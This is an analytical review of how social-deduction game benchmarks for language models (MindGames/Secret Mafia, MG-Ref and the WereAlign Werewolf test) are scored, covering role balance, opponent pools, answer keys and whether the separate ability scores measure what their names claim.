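where w(m, r) is the agent's win rate in that role and w̄(m) is the simple average of its win rates across all roles. Suppose an agent wins 70% of games as Mafia, 50% as a villager, and 40% each as doctor and detective. Its average is 50%, so its role advantages are +20, 0, −10 and −10 points. An agent that wins 90%, 70%, 60% and 60% has exactly the same role advantages, although it is much better in every role. The formula can therefore show which roles are easier, but not which agent is stronger.

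In Codenames, role advantages were centred around zero. In Secret Mafia, the Mafia role had a consistent advantage, while the other three roles tended to do worse than the agents' averages. Errors may also explain some of this difference, since the invalid actions that the program silently corrected came from doctors and detectives, who both play for the village.

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing results by role alongside the total, and one team's tests show why this helps. RLGaming improved its unlimited-division agent in several steps, raising its overall win rate from 52% to 78%. Almost all of the gain came on the village side, where the win rate rose from 16% to 60%. Every version won between 88% and 96% of its games as Mafia, so those games left little room to show improvement, and playing both sides equally often doesn't change that.

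### Dependence on the pool of opponents

During the competition's first stage, the organisers kept their own baseline agents online so that entrants always had someone to play. This let entrants inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak baselines. For the final stage, the organisers mostly matched entrants with each other, fixed the baselines' ratings and raised the minimum number of games. But the pools were small, with only seven qualified small agents in Secret Mafia. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 15 active agents per track would give more stable ratings.

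Near-identical opponents can also distort ratings. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to redundant data. If a model has found a trick for beating one particular opponent, adding five near-copies of that opponent to the tournament raises the model's rating even though it hasn't improved. In MindGames, seven of the top ten entries in the unlimited division of Colonel Blotto were versions of one team's agent. Liu and colleagues designed an alternative rating method to resist this problem, and Game Arena's equilibrium rating is based on it.

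The pool also affects whether different outcome scores agree. Wang and colleagues compared TrueSkill ratings, which account for opponents' strength, with total reward, which adds one point for a win and subtracts one for a loss. In Secret Mafia, Odyssean's small agent won 49 of 106 games, for a total reward of −8 and a rating of 18.4. Revac_8, in the unlimited division, won 43 of 52, for a total reward of +34 but a rating of only 13.9.

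Wang and colleagues partly blame opponents' errors for the small agents' high ratings, but much of the difference between the two divisions may arise simply because their ratings come from different pools and aren't on a common scale. Wang and colleagues warn against close comparisons between the divisions. Win rate and rating can also rank agents differently within one division. Among the unlimited agents, awu_v1 won 77.4% of its games and had a rating of −0.1, while an agent from the team CerebrAI won 66.0% and had a rating of 4.7. Total reward doesn't account for who the opponents were, and it also depends on how many games an agent plays. TrueSkill avoids both problems, but its ratings still depend on the reliability of the game results, including any forfeits.

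Wang and colleagues released MG-Ref, a fixed set of opponents from the 2025 competition, to give future agents a stable comparison. It contains four small agents for Secret Mafia and three for the other games, chosen for high ratings and low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games, 96 of them Secret Mafia, balanced across seats. Only the new agent's rating changes. The output includes its rating, total reward, win rate overall and by role, and error counts grouped by who caused the errors.

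This removes several of the problems above. Two teams that test their agents a year apart will face the same opponents, and neither can gain by choosing weak ones. Their agents also play with the same set of teammates, which makes comparisons fairer, although a win still doesn't show which player earned it. Errors should become much rarer. If the four reference agents err independently and as often as they did in the competition, at least one of them would make an error in about 23% of Secret Mafia games. In 2025, 99% of the games played by the top small agent contained an error.

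The reference agents for Secret Mafia come from the top of a ranking that the audit describes as dominated by robustness to errors. They reliably make legal moves, but it's less clear that they are good at deception or deduction. There are only four of them, so a developer could also tune an agent to beat them specifically. RLGaming reported a similar problem in Colonel Blotto, where its trained agents overfitted to specific patterns of play. A new agent will also be the detective in only about 16 of the 96 games, so the 95% interval for its win rate in that role extends about 25 percentage points either way. Wang and colleagues describe the Secret Mafia rating as a local estimate against these four agents and recommend reporting the error counts first.

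### Winning by other means

Even with balanced sides and reliable opponents, winning is weak evidence of social skill if the game can be won without much of it. Colonel Blotto, one of the cleanest games in the audit, involves no conversation. One team trained a network with 6.8 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model, and it won 78.4% of 1,000 games. Playing Blotto well may require predicting the opponent, but it can't show that an agent is persuasive or good at detecting lies.

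Winning a talking game can also fail to show social skill. Several MindGames teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright as Mafia, yet even the simplest version of RLGaming's unlimited agent won at least 88% of its games in that role. It may have misled the villagers in subtler ways, or they may have been bad at finding the Mafia, so a high win rate against these opponents is weak evidence of skilled deception. Another team, DeceptionNet, had its agent choose from eight intentions, such as accusing or defending someone, and fill in pre-written sentences. Wang and colleagues describe its performance as competitive.

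On the other side of the game, a player can vote correctly by guessing, as Karpov and colleagues point out, or win while making claims it has no basis for. *QUACK* checks agents' statements against what they actually saw and heard. GPT-5.5 was its strongest crew model, winning 81.1% of games, but 16.4% of its claims about locations were false and 12.1% of its accusations had no support. The other 88% of its accusations had some basis in what it had seen or what another player had said, so the wins weren't just luck. But when a model wins this often, occasional baseless accusations do it little harm, and the win rate doesn't measure how often it makes them.

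## How does a benchmark score persuasion, deception reasoning and counterfactual trade-offs separately?

WereAlign is a multiple-choice test that Song and colleagues built from televised Werewolf games. The tested model never plays, so the test avoids the problems caused by teammates, opponents and forfeits. Besides the questions used for its five ability scores, it has two tasks on how the model would vote and whom it suspects.

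Song and colleagues wanted human games because language models playing each other often produce stock phrases and odd mistakes. In one game from the Foaster tournament, the witch, who can save a player from the werewolves' attack, saved a villager. A werewolf then claimed to be the player who had been attacked, and the witch believed the claim. The researchers also rejected the common practice of having people rate speeches because they considered it too subjective.

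### Games from television

The games come from *Panda Kill*, a popular Chinese television programme. The dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games and 100 hours of video, with 48 players, 30 roles and 15 variants of the rules. After each game, a host who knows everyone's role explains the bluffs and the reasoning behind them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single programme may not represent how other people play.

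The reported amount of speech, 32.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), looks wrong. An average speech has 390 tokens, so 240 day-night cycles with a dozen speakers each would come to about 1.1 million. The reported total would also mean 90 tokens for every second of a 100-hour recording.

Speech-recognition software produced a transcript with the start and end time of each utterance. Annotators then identified the speakers from their name plates and seats, and reconstructed the votes, the night results and the use of special abilities. They also marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player (MVP), such as important role claims, exposed contradictions, calls for allies and sudden changes in the voting.

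To check this work, two annotators independently redid a tenth of the games. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for who was speaking and 0.93 for the game record. After the transcript was corrected with a list of game terms, about 4.9% of the words in a four-hour sample were wrong. These figures cover who said what and what happened, but not whether another annotator would have picked the same decisive moments.

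### Five kinds of question

**Role inference** means working out a player's hidden identity. In one item, the tested model takes the place of Player 9, who has just heard Player 12 correctly name two werewolves on the first day. The model must choose the role this suggests for Player 12. The options include a seer who learned the werewolves' identities overnight, a villager who reasoned well, and a werewolf betraying teammates to gain trust. The correct option is the role Player 12 actually had.

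**Strategic judgment** means choosing the action that most helps one's own side. In one item, the model plays the last werewolf, facing the witch, the guard and one villager on the fourth day. The witch has revealed her role and poisoned Player 6. The werewolf's options include claiming to be the witch, claiming to be the guard, proposing a draw, and posing as a villager while attacking the witch's use of poison. The answer key follows what happened next in the real game.

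**Deception reasoning** mostly involves finding a lie or a weak point in someone's story, although Song and colleagues also include keeping up a disguise. The correct option should identify a logical error or a conflict with known facts. In one item, Player 12 is the sheriff, an elected player whose vote counts extra. The sheriff's theory is that a werewolf leaving the game falsely announced that Players 5 and 12 were lovers, and that the other werewolves believed this and killed Player 5. The model has to find the most questionable step in this theory.

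Qwen3-30B-A3B answered that lovers die together, so the sheriff's survival disproves the link. But the sheriff had already called the link false, so this isn't an objection to the theory. Another option is to question why the werewolves would believe a teammate they should have known was lying, which seems a better objection. The paper gives a model's answer to each example but no answer key, so readers can't tell whether Qwen's choice counted as correct.

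**Persuasive statements** items test whether a model can interpret persuasion, not whether it can produce it. In one item, the model plays a werewolf who has said that only a werewolf would try to stir people up as Player 12 did. The model has to pick the main purpose of its remark. The options include provoking a careless reply, forcing the others to take sides, and making Player 12's appeal for votes look like typical werewolf behaviour. The correct option is the motive that best fits the situation and the speaker's position.

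**Counterfactual trade-off** is about the consequences of an action. In one item, the sheriff pushed through a vote against a player who claims to be the guard, although the witch wanted to target Player 8. The model must predict what would have happened if the sheriff had listened to the witch. One option is that Player 8 was the hunter, who shoots someone on leaving the game, and would have shot the sheriff's werewolf teammate. The instructions for writing these questions required the correct option to be something that really happened as a result of the action. In this item, however, the action never took place, so the answer has to come from reasoning about the roles.

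### How an item is made

Each question starts from a moment *t* in a game and the public information available by then:

C_t = ⟨R, H, S⟩

Here R contains the rules and players' role claims, H contains the votes and announced night results, and S contains everything players have said so far.

Annotators first drafted five example questions for each ability. Song and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro these examples and the record of a game, and asked it to write six questions per ability. The questions usually take the viewpoint of the winning side's MVP. Each question specifies which player the tested model is, the state of the game and which part of the transcript the model may use. That part must contain enough information to answer the question without revealing the answer. Questions can't rely on anything visible only in the video, such as players' facial expressions. Gemini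 also reviewed the questions and reworded any that gave too much away.

At six questions per ability, 80 games would yield about 2,400 questions if Gemini wrote one set for each game. Song and colleagues don't report how many they used.

To find the correct option, annotators read what the MVP said at that moment or just afterwards and looked at the player's next public action, such as a rebuttal or a vote. They then briefly described the decision, for example as challenging Player 7's claim to be the seer because it conflicts with the first day's votes. They avoided quoting the player so that the wording wouldn't give the answer away. It is somewhat unclear how the work was divided between the annotators and Gemini, because the prompts in the appendix ask Gemini to write both the questions and the correct answers.

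The wrong options should be tempting, and Gemini wrote them in two ways:

N = Φ_check(M1(C, Q) ∪ M2(C, Q))

Q is the question and N is the set of wrong options that remain after a human check, written Φ_check.

With M1, Gemini looks for the best action in an altered version of the situation. In the invented game from the first section, for example, the correct move is to challenge Ben's claim that he is the seer and Cleo a werewolf, because he had praised her earlier. Gemini could alter this situation in three ways:

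- It can change the assumed role of one or two players. If Ben really were the seer, the best action would be to vote for Cleo.
- It can leave out an important clue. Without Ben's earlier praise, waiting a day might seem wise.
- It can look for the action that helps the other side. The werewolves would benefit if somebody persuaded the guard to reveal himself.

With M2, Gemini reasons about the real situation, but badly. It might trust Ben because he has been friendly all morning and give too little weight to the contradiction in his story.

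Gemini also explained each correct answer, and annotators could compare the explanation with what the MVP had done. At least one printed example still has mismatched options. Its question is about Player 12's role, but its nine options are about whether somebody is the real witch. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, since the same question also appears there with options that fit.

Every finished item has one correct option and eight wrong ones, so random guessing would score 11.1%. A model has to choose a single option, and an answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect.

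### The Mechanical Wolf

The paper's main example, a strategic judgment item, depends on two special rules. A werewolf can "self-bomb" during the day by revealing their role and leaving the game, which ends the day immediately. The Mechanical Wolf is a werewolf who has copied a teammate's ability and can kill two players per night once all the other werewolves are out of the game.

On the second day, nine players are alive: three werewolves, two players with special roles and four villagers. Player 5, a fourth werewolf, has already self-bombed. Players 4 and 10 both claim to be the seer, and Player 10 says a night check showed that Player 7 is a werewolf. Player 7 claims to be the guard but is really the Mechanical Wolf.

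Player 7 answers the accusation with a speech that defends Player 7 to the village and also instructs the other werewolves. Player 7 argues that a werewolf with two kills would already have won if a partner had self-bombed, so the fact that nobody has done so proves that Player 7 is the guard, and that the village should therefore vote out Player 10. Player 7 gives the instructions as a dare, telling the other werewolves to self-bomb, kill Player 11, have another werewolf self-bomb the next day, and "leave the rest to me."

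The question is which strategy "best unifies the pack's narrative" from Player 7's point of view. The correct option is to hint that Player 4 should self-bomb immediately and publicly identify Players 10 and 11 as the seer and the guard, the two special roles to target.

Four wrong options came from M1:

- openly demand that Player 4 self-bomb, and use Player 5's exit to discredit Player 10
- attack Player 6 over an earlier theory about who the werewolves are
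- force Player 11 to claim to be the guard, then choose between Players 4 and 10
- have Player 7 self-bomb and leave the night kill to a partner

The other four came from M2:

- put the votes on Player 1 to calm things down for a day
- keep talking about the poisoning of Player 8
- eliminate Player 4 first to test the competing claims
- split the votes between Players 7 and 10 and decide late

The correct plan works because it gives the werewolves three kills, enough to eliminate both special roles if none fails. If Player 4 self-bombs, the day ends before the village can vote out Player 7, and the werewolves kill one player that night. The next day, the last partner self-bombs, and Player 7 can then kill two more players. In the 12-player rules described in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, werewolves win by eliminating either all the special roles or all the ordinary villagers, and a similar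 rule would explain why this plan is so strong. Song and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the werewolves mostly need to hit villagers, but four villagers are alive, one more than the werewolves can kill under the plan.

The first wrong option is very close to the correct one, because Player 4 self-bombs immediately in both. The main differences are whether Player 7 hints at the self-bomb or openly demands it, and whether the werewolves learn whom to target. To see why the plan works, a model has to know what a Mechanical Wolf can do. Someone who has only read about ordinary Werewolf would not know this.

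### Votes and suspicions

The second part of WereAlign tests decisions, again with public information from the viewpoint of the winning side's MVP.

For vote alignment, the model names the player it would vote to eliminate. The answer counts as correct only if the MVP voted for the same player in that round. For opponent-role inference, the model lists the players it identifies as opponents, and the benchmark scores this list against the true roles.

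Earlier studies often checked whether a model voted against real opponents. Song and colleagues separate votes from beliefs because a good player may deliberately vote against what they believe. For example, a werewolf might try to look honest by voting for a teammate who is about to be eliminated anyway. Checking only whether the vote was against an opponent would count this as a failure of deduction, even though the werewolf knows who is on each team. Vote alignment can reward a vote against an innocent player if a winning werewolf voted that way.

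### What 15 models scored

Song and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025, and ran each one five times on every item. The table gives average scores in percent. The average column covers the five kinds of question and leaves out the two decision tasks.

| Model | Role inference | Strategic judgment | Deception reasoning | Persuasive statements | Counterfactual trade-off | Average | Vote alignment | Opponent-role inference |
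|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.0 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 87.7 | 63.7 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 67.6 | 53.9 | 77.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 79.5 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 51.2 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48.1 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 78.5 | 52.1 | 60.2 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.7 | 61.4 | 56.2 | 75.3 | 43.6 | 57.6 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
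| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.2 | 67.4 | 45.6 | 74.0 | 46.2 | 55.5 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.5 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.0 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 48.8 | 60.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.3 | 58.6 | 41.9 | 61.8 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.7 | 56.2 | 42.5 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.7 | 57.4 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 34.9 |
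| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 34.7 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 44.3 | 29.3 | 36.2 | 50.9 | 43.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 31.9 | 43.2 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 28.2 | 38.4 | 23.3 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 49.6 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro leads DeepSeek-R1 by more than 10 points, but it helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Eight of the 15 models average below 50%. GPT-5-nano's score of 31.7% is nearly three times the 11.1% expected from guessing, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random.

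The models averaged 61.8% on persuasive statements, their highest score in any category, followed by 59.0% on strategic judgment. They averaged 45.5% on deception reasoning and 45.3% on counterfactual trade-offs. Every model scored higher on persuasive statements than on deception reasoning, and all but GPT-oss-20B scored higher on persuasive statements than on counterfactual trade-offs. Song and colleagues conclude that models can be fluent without being good at strategy. They single out deception and counterfactual reasoning as weaknesses, but the models averaged slightly lower on role inference, at 43.8%.

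Models with the same average score can have different strengths. GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 both averaged 60.3%, but GPT-5 scored about 10 points higher on persuasive statements, while GLM-4.5 scored about 6 points higher on deception reasoning.

The models rank differently on the decision tasks, whose answers come from recorded votes and roles. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the MVP's vote most often, and GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents. DeepSeek-R1 came fourth in vote alignment but 12th in opponent-role inference.

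The vote scores seem to be based on very few decisions. Song and colleagues don't give the number, but all 15 scores match rounded multiples of 1/165, as they would with 33 votes repeated five times. If there were only 33, the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 78.2% runs from about 62% to 89%, so its lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro may be luck. The five runs used the same items, so they can't show how much the scores would change with different ones, although Song and colleagues call the benchmark stable because most scores varied little between runs.

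Scores also depended on the role from which a model viewed the game. Models did best as the witch in the decision tasks and as a werewolf or the seer in the multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues suggest that models handle the witch's decisions well because these involve combining scattered public information, but they didn't test this.

### Rule reminders and neutral speeches

Song and colleagues suspected that a model might answer wrongly because it misunderstood an unusual rule or because it treated another player's persuasive speech as an instruction. They tested six models with two changes to the items, keeping the evidence and correct answers the same.

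The first change added a one- or two-sentence reminder, copied from the rulebook, of the rule that mattered for the item. The second replaced players' speeches with neutral summaries that kept the claims, the votes and who said what, but removed commands and similar language. For example, "Vote out Player 10!" might become "Player 7 argued for eliminating Player 10." People checked the summaries for accuracy.

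The table compares the resulting scores with the original ones, in percent. "Questions" is the average over the five abilities, and "decisions" is the average over the two decision tasks.

| Model | Questions: original | With reminder | With neutral speeches | Decisions: original | With reminder | With neutral speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
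| GPT-5-mini | 48.8 | 49.9 | 49.0 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.6 | 58.8 | 54.9 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

The original decision scores in this table are averages calculated from the main results. Some of the percentage changes printed in the paper don't match them. For example, Song and colleagues report a 4.1% fall for GPT-5-nano's decisions with neutral speeches, but the scores rise very slightly.

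Rule reminders helped the weaker models most on the questions. Song and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano gained 1.8 points, a relative improvement of 5.7%, while GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models barely changed. On decisions, five of the six models did slightly worse with reminders. Forgotten rules therefore seem to explain few of the errors, unless the reminders were too short to help.

Neutral speeches raised the decision scores of all six models, with the largest gains for Gemini-2.5-Flash (3.3 points) and DeepSeek-R1 (2.9 points). This is consistent with forceful speeches having misled them. But the same two models lost 2.7 and 3.4 points on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because many of these questions ask why a player said something in a particular way, and a neutral summary removes some of the evidence.

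These effects are all small compared with the likely noise. If the vote task really had 33 decisions, matching two more of them would raise a model's decision score by 3 points, about as much as the largest gains. Each model answered only one version of each item, to prevent it from remembering an earlier version, so the scores for the different versions may partly reflect differences between the items.

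## Do the separate scores measure the abilities they are named after?

WereAlign grades models against an answer key, so its scores are easy to reproduce, but a model that scores 80% on persuasive statements isn't necessarily persuasive. There are several reasons, some stronger than others, to doubt that the five scores measure the abilities they are named after. One of these reasons can be tested with the published results.

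### Recognising a good line

Song and colleagues describe the persuasive statements category as a test of generating persuasive remarks, but its items only require a model to interpret them. In one item, a villager publicly urges the werewolves to kill Player 12, who would otherwise "steal" the villager's spotlight. The model has to pick the villager's real motive from nine options, such as protecting Player 12 through reverse psychology, provoking Player 12, or just joking. A model could therefore score well in this category without being able to write persuasive speeches.

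Strategic judgment has a similar problem. In the Mechanical Wolf item, for example, the correct option gives the model the whole plan.

The best reply is that producing a good line depends partly on recognising one. A speaker who can't tell why a remark works will probably struggle to choose the next one. Testing real speeches also requires listeners or raters, who introduce their own problems. A review by Bean and colleagues found that 40% of language-model benchmarks use multiple choice at least partly. They describe the same trade-off, in which multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, and models can game them.

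This reply justifies using the items to test an ability that persuasion requires. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model is unpersuasive than a high score is that it is persuasive. "Reading motives" would be a more accurate name for the category.

### Whose move is correct?

Good players often disagree about what to do. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *InMind* that players in the same position can follow different but equally valid lines of reasoning. *InMind* uses 30 full games of Avalon between people, with notes on the players' reasoning, to test whether a model can capture and apply a particular player's style. WereAlign also compares models with individual players, but it treats the player's choice as the correct answer.

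One of its counterfactual trade-off items shows the difficulty. The model plays the White Wolf King, a werewolf who can leave the game and take another player with him. Player 3 withdraws from the election for sheriff, vouches for Player 10 and passes them the badge. The question asks for the most direct consequence, but four of the nine options are decisions the White Wolf King might make. He could keep posing as a villager, wait until night to consult his partners, falsely claim a special role, or immediately sacrifice himself to eliminate the new sheriff. If the correct option is one of these, the model has to guess which decision one player made in a televised game.

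Many of WereAlign's wrong options are the best move under a slightly different assumption about who holds which role, and a player who doesn't know the roles often can't rule that assumption out. This is a problem even though Song and colleagues had people check the wrong options, and even though the correct option only has to be better than the other eight, not every possible move.

The answer key also comes from players on the winning side, so the game result still influences the scores. Song and colleagues criticise win rates because a player can win despite bad decisions, which means the key may include bad decisions too.

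Suppose a villager must decide whether to trust somebody who claims to be the seer, and 70% of such claims are true. Half of all villagers trust the claim and half doubt it. The village wins 80% of games when the villager is right about the claim and 20% when the villager is wrong. Villagers who trust the claim win 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of their games, while those who doubt it win 38%. If a test-maker took one item from each winning game and used the villager's choice as the correct answer, 38% of the items would have "doubt" as the answer. A model that always chose to trust, which is the better choice given the odds, would score only 62%.

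WereAlign's answer key should be better than this, because it comes from each game's most valuable player rather than an arbitrary winner. Annotators also looked for moments such as an exposed contradiction, where the reasons for a move are fairly clear. Every model is scored against the same key, so errors in it lower the highest achievable score and add noise without necessarily favouring any model. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weaker defence of the percentages themselves.

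Some of the five abilities are more exposed to the problem than others. In deception reasoning, a logical error is still an error no matter who wins. Role inference also has objective answers, although the public evidence may have pointed to a different role. Strategic judgment is the most exposed, because its answer key is based on what happened next in the game.

### Public games and no human score

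The episodes, including the host's explanations, are on YouTube and Bilibili, so a model may have learned from transcripts or discussions of these games during training. Song and colleagues kept the host's commentary out of the prompts, but that doesn't remove anything a model already knows. Bean and colleagues recommend testing for such contamination, looking for the source material in common training data, and keeping some items private. Song and colleagues don't report doing any of these.

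There are reasons to think the effect is small. The questions and options are new, and the prompts identify players only by number, so a model would have to recognise a game from its votes and speeches. The best model gets 28% of the questions wrong, which rules out wholesale memorisation, though remembering a game could still help with some questions. Comparing scores on episodes broadcast before and after a model's training data ends would test this fairly directly.

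The lack of a human score is a more serious gap. Most benchmarks don't have one (Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in 32.4%), but it is especially important for WereAlign because the answer key consists of the original players' own choices. Those players can't serve as the baseline, but strong players who read the same transcripts could. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 72% would be an expert-level score if they agreed with the key 70% of the time, and a poor one if they agreed 95% of the time.

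Song and colleagues call deception and counterfactual reasoning weaknesses of the models, which is hard to justify without knowing how well people perform. Ranking the models against each other doesn't require a human score.

### What the percentages can show

GPT-5-nano's average of 31.7% is clearly better than chance, since a guesser would almost never score that high even on a test of just 100 questions. But the model may not have understood much. A model that ruled out six of the nine options and guessed among the rest would average 33.3%. It might rule them out from the wording alone, for example by rejecting options that contradict the question. Giving the models the questions and options without the transcript would show how well they can score from the wording alone.

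Differences between the categories are also easy to misread. The models averaged 61.8% on persuasive statements and 45.5% on deception reasoning, which could mean that they are worse at deception reasoning or that its questions are harder. The wrong options might simply be closer to the right one. A formula from educational testing, which Kearns uses for language-model benchmarks, shows how the two explanations can produce the same score. In a simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is

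P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and c is the chance of guessing correctly, here 1/9. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 55.6% right. If the difficulty rises by 1 and the ability stays the same, it gets 35.0%. A difference in difficulty of about 0.7 would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two categories.

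All 15 models scored lower on deception reasoning than on persuasive statements, which fits the explanation that the deception questions are harder. If a human baseline showed that people find both sets equally hard, the models' lower scores would be good evidence of a weakness in deception reasoning. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. For instance, difficulty can't explain why GLM-4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 on deception reasoning but lower on persuasive statements.

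Chance might explain part of it, depending on how many questions there were. The small deviations across five runs on the same items don't rule this out, because a model that always repeated its answers would have zero deviation even on a one-question test. For a score near 50%, the 95% interval would extend about 10 points either way with 100 questions per ability, and about 4.5 points with 480. Questions from the same game aren't fully independent, so the true intervals would be wider.

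Two of the printed deviations are also impossible. GPT-5's deviation for vote alignment is 0.60, which is too high for five scores between 0 and 1 and is probably a misprint for 0.06. Gemini-2.5-Flash's average has a deviation of 0.09, although none of the five scores being averaged has a deviation above 0.06. Such problems aren't unusual in the field. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

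### Do the five scores differ from one another?

One way to find out is to look for convergent and discriminant evidence, as in the first section's example of an arithmetic test. Two measures of one ability should agree more closely than measures of different abilities do, even when those two use different methods. Psychologists have used this kind of check since Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed it in 1959. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models.

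WereAlign allows a rough check of whether its scores measure the abilities they are named after. It uses nine-option questions to test two different abilities, role inference and persuasive statements, and it uses another method to test opponent-role inference, which is nearly the same ability as role inference. Song and colleagues don't report correlations between their scores, so all the correlations below are new calculations from their published averages.

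The table ranks the 15 models on each of the three scores, with 1 as the best. Tied models get the average of their ranks. The last two columns show the squared differences between a model's rank on role inference and its ranks on the other two scores.

| Model | Role inference | Persuasive statements | Opponent-role inference | d², persuasive | d², opponent-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
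| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 72.25 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 10 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
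| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 13 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 14 | 14.5 | 15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15 | 14.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Sum | | | | 44 | 254.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 15 models, n(n² − 1) is 3,360. The correlation of role inference with persuasive statements is therefore 1 − 264/3,360 = 0.92, and its correlation with opponent-role inference is 1 − 1,527/3,360 = 0.55. Correcting for ties changes neither figure at two decimal places. Role inference scores thus agree much better with scores for a different ability than with another measure of nearly the same ability, which is the opposite of what one would hope for.

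Scores in the other question categories are also strongly correlated. The ten correlations among the five categories range from 0.76 to 0.96 and average 0.86. The highest is between role inference and deception reasoning.

The low agreement could be partly because a role inference item concerns one player's exact role, while the other task requires a list of everyone on the opposing side. The opponent-role scores may also be noisy, but noise would weaken their correlation with persuasive statements just as much, and that correlation is higher, at 0.68. The difference between 0.68 and 0.55 could easily be chance, but these results don't suggest that the role inference questions are especially good at measuring role inference.

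Fifteen models are too few to establish much more than that. Treating them as independent gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.77 to 0.97 for the first correlation and 0.05 to 0.83 for the second. A test that accounts for both correlations sharing the same role inference scores suggests that chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But 13 of the 15 models come from four developers, so the models aren't really independent. The second correlation also depends heavily on one model. It rises from 0.55 to 0.68 without DeepSeek-R1, which ties for third on role inference but comes 12th at identifying opponents.

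Part of the agreement between categories comes from including very strong and very weak models, since a weak model tends to do badly at everything. Among the seven models that average above 50%, the correlation between role inference and persuasive statements falls from 0.92 to 0.54. Kearns found a similar effect across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, where the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. The same correction isn't possible for WereAlign, because several developers don't publish the size of their models.

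Kearns recommends a statistical model in which a language model's size affects a few underlying abilities, which in turn affect its test scores, with some measurement error. In a standard analysis without size, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's version, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%, which looks more like separate abilities. Kearns attributes this to including size, but a version without size that used the same curved relationship between ability and score gave almost the same split, so the curve seems to matter more. Five scores for each of 15 models is far too little data for this kind of analysis.

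The question categories overlap, which may explain some of the agreement. One strategic judgment item asks what Player 3's vote in the sheriff election reveals, but its nine options are mostly guesses about Player 3's role, so it is a role inference question. A deception reasoning item asks why Player 3 has suddenly sided with Player 6 after an emotional speech, which is much like the persuasive statements questions about the motive behind a remark.

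Shared format is another possible cause. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models more similarly than benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept. The estimated effect on the correlation was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as tests of the same kind agreed with each other. However, the main divide was between tests graded by a judge model and all the others. Both of WereAlign's methods compare an answer with a fixed key, so the study only partly supports format as the explanation.

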